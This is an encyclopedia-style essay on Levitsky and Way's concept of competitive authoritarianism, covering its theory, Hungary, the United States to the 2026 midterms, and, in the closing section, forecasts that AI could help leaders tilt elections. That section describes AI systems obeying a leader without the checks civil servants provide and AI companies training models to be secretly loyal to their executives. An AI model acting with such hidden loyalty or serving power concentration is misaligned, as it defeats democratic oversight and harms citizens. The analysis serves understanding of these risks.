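# Levitsky and Way's competitive authoritarianism and forecasts of AI-enabled democratic erosion

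## 2002–2010: what competitive authoritarianism is and why some such regimes last

Competitive authoritarianism is a form of government where opposition parties can contest elections, and sometimes win them, but the leader or party in power (the incumbent) abuses the state so heavily that the contest is unfair. The political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way coined the term in *The Rise of Competitive Authoritarianism* (2002), an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, and developed a full theory of it in a 2010 book. Scholars have since applied the concept to Hungary and the United States. The abuses it covers include capturing the press and using the tax office against critics, and some writers on artificial intelligence expect AI to make similar abuses easier.

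The concept grew out of attempts to classify the regimes that emerged in the 1990s. Single-party and military dictatorships had fallen across Africa, Latin America, Asia and the former communist bloc, and multiparty elections had spread almost everywhere. In sub-Saharan Africa, 29 countries had a legal one-party system in 1989, and none did by 1994. Yet many of the new governments harassed their critics, used television for party propaganda and inflated their vote totals. Scholars tended to classify these countries as democracies anyway, adding an adjective to mark the defect. In *Competitive Authoritarianism* (2010), Levitsky and Way noted that Zambia had been described as "stuck in transition", Albania as in "permanent transition" and Haiti as in an "unending" one. They objected that the word "transition" implied these countries were on their way to democracy, when there was little evidence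 of that for most of them.

Levitsky and Way argue that rulers with no taste for democracy held elections because the Cold War had ended. Moscow and Washington stopped funding friendly dictatorships, and Western governments, which provided most of the remaining aid, began to tie it to elections and human rights. In practice, those governments looked at little besides the elections, so a ruler could satisfy them with a passable vote every few years and keep the courts, broadcasters and police working for the governing party. By Levitsky and Way's count, 33 regimes fit this description by 1995, more than the number of full democracies in the developing and post-communist world.

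### Between democracy and full authoritarianism

The 2002 article sets out four minimum criteria for democracy: citizens choose the executive and legislature in open, free and fair elections; virtually all adults can vote; the state broadly protects political rights and civil liberties, including the freedom to criticise the government without reprisal; and elected officials govern without being controlled by the military or clergy. Every democracy occasionally breaches some of these criteria. For Levitsky and Way, a country stops being a democracy when the breaches become so frequent and serious that government and opposition no longer compete on roughly equal terms.

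Competitive authoritarianism involves breaches of the first and third criteria. Countries that fail on one of the others are a different kind of hybrid regime. Examples are Latvia in the early 1990s, which denied citizenship to many residents of Russian descent, and Iran, where clerics limit what elected politicians can do.

Competitive authoritarianism also differs from full authoritarianism, where the opposition has no viable legal route to executive power. Some fully authoritarian regimes, such as China and Cuba, are "closed" and have no meaningful national democratic institutions. Others, which political scientists call "hegemonic", hold multiparty elections, but everyone knows who will win. In Azerbaijan in 1993, for example, the authorities excluded every major opposition candidate, and Heydar Aliyev won with 99 percent of the vote. The line between competitive and full authoritarianism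 can be fine. Levitsky and Way scored Malaysia as competitive because opposition parties operated legally and fought for nearly every seat in parliament. They scored neighbouring Singapore as fully authoritarian because legal controls kept the opposition from contesting most seats. Fraud alone does not make a regime fully authoritarian. In Serbia in 2000 and Ukraine in 2004, it came to about 10 percent of the vote, enough to change the result but too little to make voting pointless.

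If Levitsky and Way are right, an opposition victory does not prove that a country was a democracy before the election or has become one since. Incumbents lost in Zambia in 1991 and in Malawi in 1994, in elections that were far from fair, and their successors governed much as they had. The concept therefore conflicts with the political scientist Adam Przeworski's influential definition of democracy as a system in which parties lose elections, under which uncertainty about the outcome is the sign of a democracy.

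What sets these regimes apart from full dictatorships is that the incumbent has to live with institutions that the opposition can use. The 2002 article identifies four such arenas:

- **Elections.** Nicaragua's Sandinista government held the state and the army in 1990, and lost the presidency at the polls.
- **The legislature.** Boris Yeltsin faced such determined resistance from Russia's parliament in 1993 that he dissolved it and sent in tanks.
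- **The courts.** In 1997 Peru's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against President Alberto Fujimori's bid for a third term. Fujimori's allies in Congress dismissed the judges responsible, and the affair dogged the government for years.
- **The media.** Peruvian journalists exposed the forged signatures that had helped Fujimori's camp to register for the election of 2000.

In each arena, the incumbent faces the same dilemma. An incumbent who crushes a legal challenge that most people consider legitimate loses support at home and invites isolation abroad, but one who allows it to proceed may lose power. Yeltsin and Fujimori both crushed such challenges, but neither could do so without attracting attention.

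### How to fail the test with a clean ballot

In their 2010 book, Levitsky and Way added a fifth attribute of democracy, a reasonably level playing field. They admit that much of it could fall under "free and fair elections" or "civil liberties". They list it separately because unequal access to money and media has much of its effect between elections, where assessments of the vote tend to miss it, and because some of the methods violate nobody's civil liberties. For example, a government plainly attacks press freedom if it shuts down a newspaper, but arguably doesn't if its business allies buy the paper, though the effect on readers may be much the same.

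Because all incumbents have some advantage, the playing field counts as uneven only if officials widely abuse state institutions for partisan ends, if this systematically favours the incumbent over the opposition, and if it seriously limits the opposition's ability to organise and compete. The large advantage that sitting members of the US Congress have in their own districts doesn't count, because members of both parties have it.

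Money is the easiest part to measure. Taiwan's ruling Kuomintang owned a business empire worth about $4.5 billion and outspent its opponents by more than 50 to 1. Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party admitted spending 13 times as much in 1994 as the two main opposition parties combined. Governments can also cut off their opponents' funding. In Ukraine, the tax authorities routinely targeted firms that financed the opposition.

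Governments can control the media without a censor. Under Leonid Kuchma, Ukraine's president in the late 1990s and early 2000s, the presidential chief of staff owned a popular television station and sent all the major channels written orders on how to cover events. Peru's intelligence service signed contracts paying private broadcasters up to $1.5 million a month to limit their coverage of opposition parties.

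Governments gain uneven access to the law by packing or bribing the bodies that should act as referees. In Malaysia, a packed judiciary let Prime Minister Mahathir Mohamad imprison a chief rival, Anwar Ibrahim, on dubious charges. With these bodies on its side, a government can also use ordinary laws against its opponents. By 1997, independent newspapers in Croatia had faced more than 230 government-sponsored libel suits. Such suits can be technically correct and still be abusive because of whom the government chooses to sue.

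None of this requires ballot-stuffing. Mexico's 1994 election was technically clean, but one scholar still likened it to a soccer match in which one side had eleven players plus the umpire and the other had six or seven players. Botswana is a clearer case. Voting and counting there were reasonably honest, but access to money and media was so unequal that Levitsky and Way classed the country as competitive authoritarian, even though the democracy monitor Freedom House rated it above Argentina in the early 2000s. Deciding when a handicap is "serious" takes judgment, and Levitsky and Way accept that their coding is subjective in that sense. They defend it by pointing out that they publish the criteria and the score for every case, so others can check them. The category is also wide, ranging from near-democracies such as Slovakia in the early 1990s to Zimbabwe in the mid-2000s, which was close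 to full authoritarianism.

### Linkage, leverage and organisational power

After defining competitive authoritarianism, Levitsky and Way asked why some of these regimes became democracies while others remained authoritarian. They assume that incumbents want to keep power and will break the law to do so, and their theory focuses on what constrains them.

The first factor is linkage, the density of a country's ties to the United States and the European Union through trade, investment, migration, diplomacy, media and organisations of all sorts. Where linkage is high, abuses make news abroad and Western governments are more likely to react. More people at home stand to lose from isolation, and the opposition gains money and prestige. Rulers therefore tend to give up power when challenged instead of cracking down. Their successors face the same pressures, so a change of government in these countries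 usually brought a change of regime too.

Where linkage is low, the outcome depends on the incumbent's organisational power. *Competitive Authoritarianism* measures this mainly by the scope and cohesion of the state's coercive agencies and the governing party, with control over the economy as a further source of strength. Scope is how far an organisation reaches into society, such as whether the police can watch a provincial town or the party has a branch there. Cohesion is how reliably its members obey, especially in a crisis, when they may be ordered to fire on a crowd or falsify a vote count. Parties that rely on patronage alone tend to split when the money runs short or the leader has to retire, while a shared history of violent struggle keeps parties together much more reliably.

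Leverage, the third factor, is a country's vulnerability to Western pressure. It matters most when linkage and organisational power are both low. A weak government can survive if its country is too important to punish, as Russia was, or if another power will fund it, as happened in Cameroon and Gabon. Without such protection it is likely to fall, but the same weakness means few institutions can restrain the next government, so that government is usually authoritarian too.

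| Linkage | Organisational power | Leverage | Expected result | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High or low | Secondary | Democracy | Slovakia, Guyana, Macedonia |
| Low | High | Secondary | Stable authoritarianism | Malaysia, Zimbabwe |
| Low | Low | Low | Stable authoritarianism, despite a weak state or party | Cameroon, Gabon |
| Low | Low | High | Unstable authoritarianism | Georgia, Malawi, Zambia |

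To test this, Levitsky and Way took all 35 regimes that were or became competitive authoritarian between 1990 and 1995 and followed them until 2008. Fifteen democratised. Ten were stable, meaning that the incumbent or a chosen successor held on for at least three terms. The other ten were unstable, meaning that the incumbent fell at least once and the new government was not democratic either. The regional pattern fits the theory rather well. In Eastern Europe and the Americas, the two high-linkage regions, ten of twelve countries democratised, and the exceptions, Albania and Haiti, were unstable. Elsewhere, five of 23 countries democratised and ten were stable. Levitsky and Way acknowledge that the theory did not predict democracy in Benin, Ghana or Ukraine. They also limit the claim about linkage to periods when the liberal West dominates the international system, so they do not expect ties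 to the West to have had the same effect during the Cold War.

Kenya illustrates the theory. Like most of Africa, it had low linkage, so the theory's first step gives no reason to expect democracy there. But it depended on Western aid, and when donors suspended new aid in late 1991, President Daniel arap Moi legalised opposition parties within weeks. This led to elections but little other democratic change. "Politics . . . is not like football, deserving a level playing field," Moi said, and gangs with ties to the governing party attacked its opponents.

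The party, the Kenya African National Union, had been in office since independence. It lacked cohesion because it was held together mainly by patronage. This weakness began to show when Moi had to step down in 2002. A retiring autocrat needs a successor who is loyal enough to protect him from prosecution and popular enough to win, and such people are rare. Moi chose a successor for his loyalty. Raila Odinga, an opposition leader who had earlier joined the government in exchange for police protection and patronage, then led a mass defection, and the party lost the election. The winners took over a state that still favoured whoever ran it. The 2007 election ended in a crisis, and Levitsky and Way still classified Kenya as an unstable competitive authoritarian regime in 2008. In Zimbabwe, by contrast, the ruling party had come out of a liberation war, and it stayed intact through a severe economic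 crisis and kept power.

### Are these regimes stable at all?

The political scientist Samuel Huntington wrote in 1991 that a liberalised dictatorship could not last: "The halfway house does not stand." Levitsky and Way replied that many do last. Of their 35 regimes, 19 stayed competitive authoritarian for 15 years or more, about as long as the military regime in Chile. Other scholars adopted the idea that such regimes could be durable. In their research review, *Democratization During the Third Wave*, Haggard and Kaufman (2016) listed the proliferation of "stable competitive authoritarian regimes" among the disappointments of democracy's spread since the 1970s.

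Christopher Carothers (2018), in *The Surprising Instability of Competitive Authoritarianism*, re-examined the same 35 regimes and reached the opposite conclusion. Most had democratised or given way to new autocracies, and the quasi-democratic institutions that supposedly sustained them had often contributed to their fall. Extracts in Democracy Digest's *When democracies collapse, what remains?* describe four ways this can happen. Even when competition is unfair, the opposition has legal ways to build support. Rigging an election may anger people more than never holding one. Opposition gains may frighten the ruler into full authoritarianism. And a government that claims to be democratic gives up other justifications for its rule, such as revolution or religion, although Carothers considers this last point the most speculative.

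Levitsky and Way already concede much of this. By their count, incumbents lost power at least once in 25 of the 35 countries. The figure of 19 long-lived regimes is also weaker evidence of durability than it seems, because it measures how long the type of regime lasted, regardless of who governed. Only ten of the 19 are in the stable group. In six others, including Kenya and Zambia, the government changed but the regime did not, and the remaining three (Benin, Macedonia and Mexico) eventually democratised. The selection of cases also makes these regimes look more durable. Levitsky and Way excluded regimes that collapsed within a single term, such as Bulgaria's and Niger's, and included some that were already old in 1990, such as Malaysia's, which they date from 1957.

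Part of the dispute is about what must stay the same for a regime to count as stable. Russia had become fully authoritarian by about 2007. The book classifies it as stable authoritarianism because the incumbents kept power, while Carothers counts such a change as one way competitive authoritarianism breaks down. Both descriptions are accurate. Carothers has the stronger case on the narrower question of whether countries stay in the category, and Levitsky and Way (2020) more or less conceded this. They agreed that membership had been "relatively fluid" after the Cold War, and described Albania, Benin and Ukraine as having swung back and forth between competitive authoritarianism and democracy. The book had counted Benin and Ukraine among the fifteen countries that democratised.

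## 2010–2026: how the concept came to be applied to established democracies

In *The New Competitive Authoritarianism*, Levitsky and Way (2020) updated their list of regimes. They counted 32 competitive authoritarian regimes in 2019, against 35 in the early 1990s, but more than half of the 32 were new to the list. Of the original 35, fifteen were now democracies and five, including Russia and Nicaragua, were fully authoritarian. Of the other fifteen, ten had been competitive authoritarian throughout and five had become so again after a break. The 2010 book had also counted fifteen democracies, but Benin had since dropped out and Malaysia, one of the book's examples of stable authoritarianism, had joined.

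Guinea, Kyrgyzstan and Uganda became competitive authoritarian as full authoritarian rule loosened, while Bolivia, Hungary, the Philippines and Turkey did so as their democracies declined. Levitsky and Way left Armenia, the Gambia, Malaysia and Ukraine out of their count because power there had recently changed hands, and they gave the new governments the benefit of the doubt.

Hungary did not fit the theory's expectation that countries with dense ties to the West would become or stay democratic. Nearly every competitive authoritarian regime of the early 1990s in East-Central Europe and the Americas had democratised by 2004, but by 2019 six countries in those regions with dense Western ties were competitive authoritarian. Levitsky and Way explain this by arguing that the West had lost both the power and the will to punish abuses. Rulers could find money elsewhere. Nicaragua, for example,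 received subsidised oil and an estimated $4.5 billion in aid from Venezuela. Local business leaders and officials also had less reason to resist a ruler once they stopped expecting the country to lose its Western ties over his behaviour. Levitsky and Way's book had limited its claim about linkage to periods of Western dominance, so Hungary doesn't refute it. But they now put that period at roughly fifteen years, so the theory's most successful prediction applies to a fairly short time.

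### Why rulers still hold elections they might lose

Few rulers abolished competition altogether, even if abuse had become less risky. Cambodia's Hun Sen was an exception, banning the main opposition party once he had Chinese support. Levitsky and Way's international explanation is that Western democracies were still the world's most influential states and no rival model had the appeal that fascism had in the 1930s or single-party rule had in the 1960s. Even people with little attachment to liberal principles also like being able to vote out a bad government.

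The main domestic reason is what Way calls pluralism by default, in which political competition survives because the ruler is too weak to end it. In Kyrgyzstan in 2010, a few thousand lightly armed protesters overwhelmed the police and brought down President Kurmanbek Bakiyev. In Madagascar, the army stood aside in 2002 when crowds protested a stolen election, and in 2009 army units mutinied against the next president.

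A weak party can have the same effect as a weak army. Ukraine's president Petro Poroshenko came to power in 2014 with a party that had no website or known telephone number. In late 2018 he declared martial law, which would have postponed the coming election, but opposition from his own allies helped force him to back down, and he then lost the election badly. Africa, the region with the weakest states, had 21 of the 32 regimes. Competition of this kind does not rest on democratic commitment, so it would be in danger if a ruler acquired the missing capacity.

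In a poor country with weak courts and a struggling press, even an unpopular and fairly inept leader can tilt the playing field against the opposition. Hungary, Turkey, the Philippines and Venezuela had more independent judges, stronger private sectors and opposition parties with money, so they became competitive authoritarian in a different way. A leader in such a country first needs a large electoral majority, usually won by turning voters against an established elite, and then uses it to rewrite the rules legally. The methods have to be subtle because people at home and abroad are watching.

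### Hungary after 2010

Levitsky and Way call Hungary the clearest case of the newer route. Power had changed hands there in five elections between 1990 and 2010, and the country had joined the European Union in 2004. In 2010, Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won more than two-thirds of the seats in parliament after a corruption scandal discredited its opponents.

Fidesz first took control of the institutions that could have stopped it. Claiming that a communist "deep state" controlled the courts, it passed a new fundamental law in 2011 that removed key checks on the prime minister. It enlarged the Constitutional Court and filled it with loyalists, and the court stopped mattering politically. It did the same to the National Election Commission, which then rejected nearly all election complaints on formal grounds.

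The government put pressure on the media through their owners. One target was Origo, the country's most-read news website and a sharp critic of the government. In *The Price of American Authoritarianism*, Levitsky, Way and Daniel Ziblatt (2026) describe how the government used its control over licences and contracts to persuade Origo's parent company, Magyar Telekom, to fire the editor and later to sell the site. A company with ties to Orbán outbid its rivals with money from friendly banks, and the criticism stopped. By late 2018, Fidesz allies controlled more than 500 outlets.

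The Hungarian state placed its advertisements with friendly outlets, and many companies stopped buying time on the opposition station Klubrádió because they feared political consequences. Many independent outlets ran out of revenue and closed. The government could blame the closures on market conditions, which were hurting news businesses everywhere.

Finally, Fidesz redrew the electoral districts in its own favour and abolished the second round of parliamentary elections, which had given weaker opposition parties a better chance. It also banned campaign advertising on private media, so television campaigning took place mostly on the biased state channels. In 2014 its vote share fell from 53 to 45 percent, but it kept its two-thirds majority of seats without outright fraud on election day.

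The EU did little about this for almost a decade. Fidesz belonged to the European People's Party, the dominant conservative bloc in the European Parliament, whose members protected Orbán until they suspended his party in March 2019. Levitsky and Way concluded that Orbán's hold on power "appears secure", given the uneven playing field and the weak, divided opposition.

### The United States crosses the line, or doesn't

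The 2020 article discussed the United States only as a country where similar tendencies had appeared, such as state voter identification laws that made it harder for poorer and minority citizens to vote. In February 2025, a month into Donald Trump's second term, Levitsky and Way applied their concept to the United States in *Foreign Affairs* and predicted that American democracy would probably break down before that term ended. Levitsky later told NPR's Frank Langfitt that he and Way had "never imagined" applying the concept to the United States (*Is the U.S. slipping into 'Competitive Authoritarianism?'*, 2026).

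In December 2025, Levitsky and colleagues wrote that the United States had already become competitive authoritarian. They argue that the Trump administration removed professional officials from the Justice Department and the FBI, installed loyalists and used the agencies against critics. Targets included New York's attorney general, Letitia James, and Senator Adam Schiff, both accused of mortgage fraud. Determined investigators can find a mistake in almost anyone's paperwork, so the abuse lies in the choice of whom to investigate, as it did with Croatia's libel suits in the 1990s. Even when a case fails, the target loses time and money, and their reputation suffers. Trump also ordered an investigation of ActBlue, a platform that raises money for Democrats, and the Federal Communications Commission opened inquiries into several major networks. According to the article, none of the three previous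 presidents had done anything comparable.

The classification depends more on how the abuses affect the opposition than on the abuses themselves. The best evidence of this effect is about lawyers. Large, top-tier firms represented the plaintiffs in about 75 percent of the lawsuits against Trump's executive orders in his first term. In 2025 the share was 15 percent, after the administration had threatened several such firms with the loss of clients and security clearances. The plaintiffs still found lawyers, but in smaller firms with less money. Some wealthy donors also held back, and Reid Hoffman, one of the Democrats' largest, said he feared retribution. The effect on the press is harder to judge. CBS cancelled the talk show of Stephen Colbert, a critic of Trump, but editors' decisions not to run stories leave few traces.

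In October, Levitsky and Way (2026) gave the judgement a more systematic basis in *Competitive Authoritarianism in America*. They scored the United States on the eleven criteria they had devised for their original 35 regimes and found it comparable to Orbán's Hungary, though far milder than Russia or Serbia in the 1990s. They describe the slide into authoritarianism as modest and reversible.

They also expect the new regime not to last. Their main reason is countervailing power, the resources outside the government's control that citizens can use to resist it. The United States has hundreds of billionaires, dozens of law firms with revenues of at least $1 billion a year and more than 1,700 private universities and colleges, and no government can buy off or intimidate all of them. Levitsky and colleagues had already named other obstacles, including independent courts, powerful state governors,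 a professional military and an opposition united in a single party.

Trump's unpopularity is another obstacle to authoritarian rule. Hugo Chávez in Venezuela and Vladimir Putin in Russia had approval ratings above 80 percent when they imposed it, while Trump's was in the low 40s in late 2025 and lower a year later. The December article therefore forecast prolonged instability as the most likely outcome, rather than dictatorship or recovery. Unless the Republican Party changed radically, the best outcome for the United States over the next decade would probably be alternation between a poorly functioning democracy and competitive authoritarianism, depending on which party governed, much as happened in Ukraine in the 1990s and early 2000s.

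### The case against the classification

Other scholars think the United States has remained a democracy. *Authoritarianism, Reform, or Capture?*, an essay finished in June 2025 and published that year in American Affairs, makes the most detailed argument that Levitsky and Way misapplied their concept. It starts from their concession in February 2025 that judges, federalism and the military would constrain Trump, and that Republicans could lose the 2028 elections. The critics reply that a country where this is true is a democracy.

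The critics add that competitive authoritarian rulers usually manage elections by controlling the commissions that count the votes, rewriting the electoral system, and co-opting governors and mayors. They found no systematic equivalent in the United States. The governing party had outspent Trump in 2024 and lost. Most newspapers and broadcasters were reporting aggressively on the new administration, and opposition politicians campaigned freely. The critics see the upheaval in the civil service as either an attempt at reform or "state capture", in which powerful private interests bend the state to their own benefit. Both can happen in a democracy. They consider it "conceptual stretching" to call the result competitive authoritarianism, using the political scientist Giovanni Sartori's term for making a concept fit new cases by loosening its meaning.

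Part of this argument relies on a stricter definition than Levitsky and Way's. The critics describe a system where the opposition cannot conceivably win unless the government blunders badly or a crisis intervenes, but incumbents lost power at least once in most of the regimes Levitsky and Way studied for their book. The critics also apply Way's phrase "pluralist by default" to the United States, which they consider too large, varied and decentralised to capture. Way's phrase describes countries with weak states, many of them competitive authoritarian, so it does not rule out competitive authoritarianism. The essay also predates much of the evidence in the December article.

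The point about the opposition's resources is harder to answer. In the 2010 book, a playing field counted as uneven only if the incumbent's abuses seriously limited the opposition's ability to compete. In October 2026, Levitsky described a lower bar to Aaron Rupar and Thor Benson (2026), in *Steve Levitsky on the slide into "competitive authoritarianism"*. He said the test is whether people change their behaviour so that the field "starts to tilt", and he saw "a modest tilt" in the way media companies had begun to adjust their programming. It is not obvious that a modest tilt seriously limits the opposition's ability to compete, especially if the opposition is a party with the countervailing power that Levitsky and Way describe.

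The comparison with Hungary has a similar difficulty. The overall amount of abuse may be about the same in the two countries, but the methods differ. Orbán rewrote the constitution, captured the election commission and put hundreds of media outlets under his allies' control, but he mostly avoided arresting anyone. Trump used prosecutors openly and had entrenched his power much less. Scholars quoted by Langfitt noted that the comedian Jimmy Kimmel was still on the air even though Trump had repeatedly called for him to be fired. Levitsky accepts that the United States is "obviously a borderline case" about which "smart people will disagree".

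### Two elections in 2026

In April 2026, Orbán lost by a landslide after 16 years in power, and Péter Magyar succeeded him (KVCR). Jon Bateman and Thomas Carothers noted in *Why Orbán Lost and What Happens Next* (2026) that Orbán had spent much of that time tilting elections in his favor. But the economy was poor, corruption was rampant, and this time the opposition was united. In 2014 and 2018, a split between the Socialists and the far-right party Jobbik had let his party, Fidesz, win easily.

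The 2020 forecast depended on both a tilted playing field and a divided opposition. Once the opposition was no longer divided, the tilted field was not enough to keep the government in power. The result contradicts the forecast but not the classification of Hungary as competitive authoritarian, since oppositions can win under such regimes. By the book's reasoning, the type of regime Hungary has now depends on what Magyar's government does with the courts, agencies and media it has inherited.

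The American midterm congressional elections followed on 3 November, and Democrats won both chambers. They flipped seven Republican-held Senate seats, according to Jesus Mesa's *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (2026). Lane Kenworthy's *The 2026 US Midterms* (2026) estimates that they finished with about 57 percent of the House and 55 percent of the Senate. Turnout was about 49 percent, the highest in a midterm since the 1940s.

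Kenworthy lists the administration's attempts to prevent early voting, block certain people from voting, prosecute election workers and have some results thrown out. Courts ruled against it in all 30 cases, and Republican presidents had appointed many of the judges. In Hungary, by contrast, Fidesz had filled both the highest court and the election commission with loyalists before the 2014 election.

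Attempts to redraw districts did not save the Republicans either. Republican legislators in North Carolina had designed a map to give their party eleven of the state's fourteen House seats, but Democrats appeared to have won ten. In *What the midterm showed about American democracy* (Sides and Lee 2026), the political scientist Frances Lee explained to John Sides why such maps can backfire. To win extra seats, a party has to spread its voters thinly, and a strong swing can then unseat incumbents who used to be safe.

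Lee had predicted in September that the vote would follow the normal pattern of midterms, and had said that this forecast could prove her wrong. The forecast was correct. Republican losses were almost exactly what past midterms would lead one to expect for a president with approval in the mid to upper 30s, and Trump accepted the result. This is probably the best evidence against the classification, because Democrats facing a serious handicap should have won fewer seats than the pattern of earlier midterms implied. It isn't conclusive, because the Democrats' lead in the popular vote was the largest since the 1970s, and a swing of that size could hide a handicap that would have decided a closer race.

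Several scholars took the result as a vindication of American democracy. Michael McFaul (2026), in *Democracy in America Bent but Did Not Break*, wrote the next day that Trump's autocratic project was winding down. Way had already rejected that reading in late October, when he told Perry Bacon (2026), in *America's Authoritarian Era Won't End Next Week*, that the country would remain competitive authoritarian even after a Democratic wave. His position follows from the definition of competitive authoritarianism, which depends on how the incumbent uses the state, not on who wins. No election result could therefore count against the classification unless the two sides first agreed on how large a handicap for the opposition to look for.

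Saskia Brechenmacher (2026), in *The Midterm Results Are Not a Clean Bill of Health*, takes a middle position. She grants that decentralised elections and many lower courts held up, and that most attempts to prosecute Trump's opponents failed. But Trump had dismissed seventeen inspectors general, the officials who look for abuses inside federal agencies, and the Justice Department remained politicised. She also doubts that voters were acting to defend democracy, since high prices and the war with Iran did much to turn them against Trump. The midterms gave Democrats the power to investigate the administration and block its legislation, but left Trump in charge of the Justice Department and the FBI. Levitsky and Way consider a change of president likely, but it cannot come through an election before 2028.

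## 2019–2026: forecasts that AI will help governments tilt the playing field

Early forecasts about AI and repression dealt mainly with countries that were already authoritarian. The political scientist Steven Feldstein (2019) argued in *The Road to Digital Unfreedom* that autocrats would need fewer police and soldiers if AI software did much of the watching. Repression otherwise takes large numbers of both, and they cost money and may turn on the ruler. Feldstein also thought autocrats had a growing need for such tools. Coups accounted for 48.6 percent of their departures from office between 1946 and 1988 but only 13 percent between 1989 and 2017, when popular revolts and election defeats became the most common causes. This gave rulers more reason to watch the public and manage elections, and Feldstein expected AI to help them do both.

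Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright made a similar argument in *The Digital Dictators* (2020), comparing AI surveillance with the work of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. In 1989 the Stasi had almost 100,000 regular employees and between 500,000 and two million informants in a country of about 16 million people. Even the lowest estimate amounts to one informant for every 32 people. They wrote that AI could monitor more people at far lower cost, because software would read people's messages instead of paid staff.

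It is less clear how much AI reduces the cost of repression. In Xinjiang, the Chinese region Feldstein used as an example, the authorities reportedly budgeted $27 million for security projects in 2015 and over $1 billion in the first three months of 2017 alone. They still employed tens of thousands of agents. Feldstein argued that a comparable system without AI would have cost more, but he did not estimate how much more.

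Both articles are about autocracy in general, but one of Feldstein's scenarios comes close to competitive authoritarianism. In it, a ruler has to hold an election and looks for new ways to guarantee victory, such as forged videos of challengers, presumably because there is some risk of losing.

Feldstein left open whether democracies would use AI in the same way. He recalled the Church Committee, a US Senate inquiry set up after 1975 allegations that intelligence agencies had spied on civil rights activists and protesters. In *How Artificial Intelligence Systems Could Threaten Democracy* (2019), he wrote that even governments with strong rule-of-law traditions were tempted to abuse the technology, though he expected the worst damage in countries with unaccountable institutions.

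### How AI could strengthen an elected leader

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought applied the argument to established democracies in *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025). Much of their report concerns seizures of power with military robots, but one section covers backsliding, in which a head of state works within the political system to remove checks on executive power. They assume AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as strategy, persuasion and hacking, which was well beyond the systems of the time. They don't use Levitsky and Way's concept in the section, although they warn in a footnote that weaker accountability could turn democracies into "hybrid" regimes. The links drawn below between their argument and Levitsky and Way's theory are this reference's own.

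Governments have many legal powers that they seldom use because they lack the staff. Cheap AI labour would let a leader use them fully, including for surveillance and for enforcing the law selectively against opponents. In Levitsky and Way's theory, this would increase the state's scope, meaning its reach into society. *Measuring Organizational Power* (Levitsky and Way 2012), an appendix to their book, reserves the highest score for states with a large, well-equipped security apparatus that can monitor the opposition in individual villages or neighbourhoods. AI might give a government that reach without the large apparatus.

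AI could let a government investigate many more of its opponents. Suppose, as an invented example, that a tax agency has 200,000 staff hours a year for investigations and each one takes 200 hours, so it can open 1,000 cases a year. If AI does most of the reading and drafting and cuts the staff time to 10 hours per case, the same people can open 20,000. An agency that wanted to hurt the opposition would have to concentrate on prominent targets if it could open only 1,000 cases, but with 20,000 it could also go after local donors, small newspapers and candidates for town councils.

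This matters for Levitsky and Way's argument that countervailing power will keep competitive authoritarianism from lasting in the United States. The agency in the example could not have investigated all of the country's roughly 1,700 private universities and colleges in a single year. With AI, it could do so and still have capacity for about 18,000 other investigations.

The agency would still face limits. Judges would work no faster than before, so most cases would have to wait, and independent courts could throw out the weak ones. The courts would limit convictions more than harassment, because even a failed investigation burdens the target. Targets could also use AI to answer the agency's questions more cheaply. Public reaction might matter more, since 20,000 investigations affect many more families and businesses than 1,000 do, and a search wide enough to catch most opponents will also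 flag many harmless people. But the example only requires AI to save a lot of staff time, not to outperform the best human experts.

Civil servants can delay or refuse an order they consider illegitimate, or tell the press about it. A leader who replaced them with obedient AI systems would remove that check. Forethought is especially concerned about this happening in bodies whose job is to restrain the executive, such as electoral commissions.

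The closest match in Levitsky and Way's theory is cohesion, the reliability with which the state's employees obey. They score it as low if security officials have recently attempted a coup, deserted on a large scale or refused major orders. *Competitive Authoritarianism* describes how Georgia's president, Eduard Shevardnadze, gave up power when he faced fairly small crowds because he no longer controlled his security forces. The police had gone three months without pay. To score high, a state normally needs a bond stronger than pay, such as a shared war, ethnicity or ideology. A ruler can't easily create such a bond, but AI systems wouldn't need one, or wages, to obey.

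Such obedience is not guaranteed. Forethought expects public pressure for government AI to follow the law and ethical norms as well as instructions. But leaders have an interest in demanding personal loyalty, and their legitimate authority makes it hard to specify when a system should refuse them. In a constitutional crisis, for instance, different authorities may disagree about what is legal.

A leader might also come to depend on whoever built the systems. Forethought warns that an AI company's executives could train models to be secretly loyal to them, and that outsiders might not detect it. The leader would then have fewer police officers to fear but would have to trust a supplier, which is another form of the problem Feldstein described.

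A leader with exclusive access to a large, highly skilled AI workforce could use it to plan campaigns, target disinformation, find legal loopholes and dismantle checks on power while keeping plausible deniability. The AI workforce would then perform some of the functions of a strong governing party, which in Levitsky and Way's theory helps the incumbent win elections and keeps powerful allies from defecting. AI seems better suited to helping win elections than to preventing defections. Kenya's governing party lost in 2002 after many of its own politicians defected, and it is not obvious that better campaign advice would have kept them.

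The advantage also depends on exclusive access, since an opposition with equally good models would get equally good advice. Forethought expects access to narrow as training costs rise, governments centralise development for security reasons and companies keep their most dangerous capabilities to themselves. In *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar acknowledges that strong commercial competition could instead keep making better models available to everyone.

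Even exclusive access to the best AI models would not always make the playing field uneven in Levitsky and Way's sense, because the incumbent must gain the advantage by abusing the state. A president who reserved the models on grounds of national security and then used them in a re-election campaign would meet that condition, but a party that bought better software with its own money would not.

Governments that depend on oil revenue tend to be less accountable than those that depend on their citizens' taxes, a pattern known as the resource curse. Forethought suggests that taxes on AI companies could have a similar effect, because leaders would have less economic reason to keep citizens prosperous, and citizens would have less power to resist.

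*Tearing at the Seams* (von Knebel, 2026) argues that rulers extended the vote partly because they needed mass armies, taxes to pay for wars and an educated workforce. Most of Europe's universal suffrage laws date from around major wars. If machines can fight and work, rulers have less reason to make such concessions. Von Knebel draws on existing research and points out weaknesses in some of it. For example, spending on education could take decades to pay off, so an individual factory owner had little to gain from supporting it. The reasons people got the vote may also differ from the reasons they still have it.

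AI revenue resembles what Levitsky and Way call control over the economy only if the incumbent controls the AI companies. In a fictional scenario in Hadshar's profile, AI companies generate most US federal tax revenue by 2032. The president proposes to block a merger between two of them, but the proposal fails after a council that includes the companies' executives produces models predicting economic collapse. In this scenario, the government's dependence on the companies has made the elected incumbent weaker.

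AI could also help a would-be autocrat win office. Forethought expects AI to cause upheaval through job losses and divisive new issues, such as whether AI systems should have rights, and earlier research links upheaval to democratic backsliding. A would-be autocrat could then follow the route of Hungary's Fidesz, which won office with the help of a scandal and then rewrote the rules.

### Beyond competitive authoritarianism

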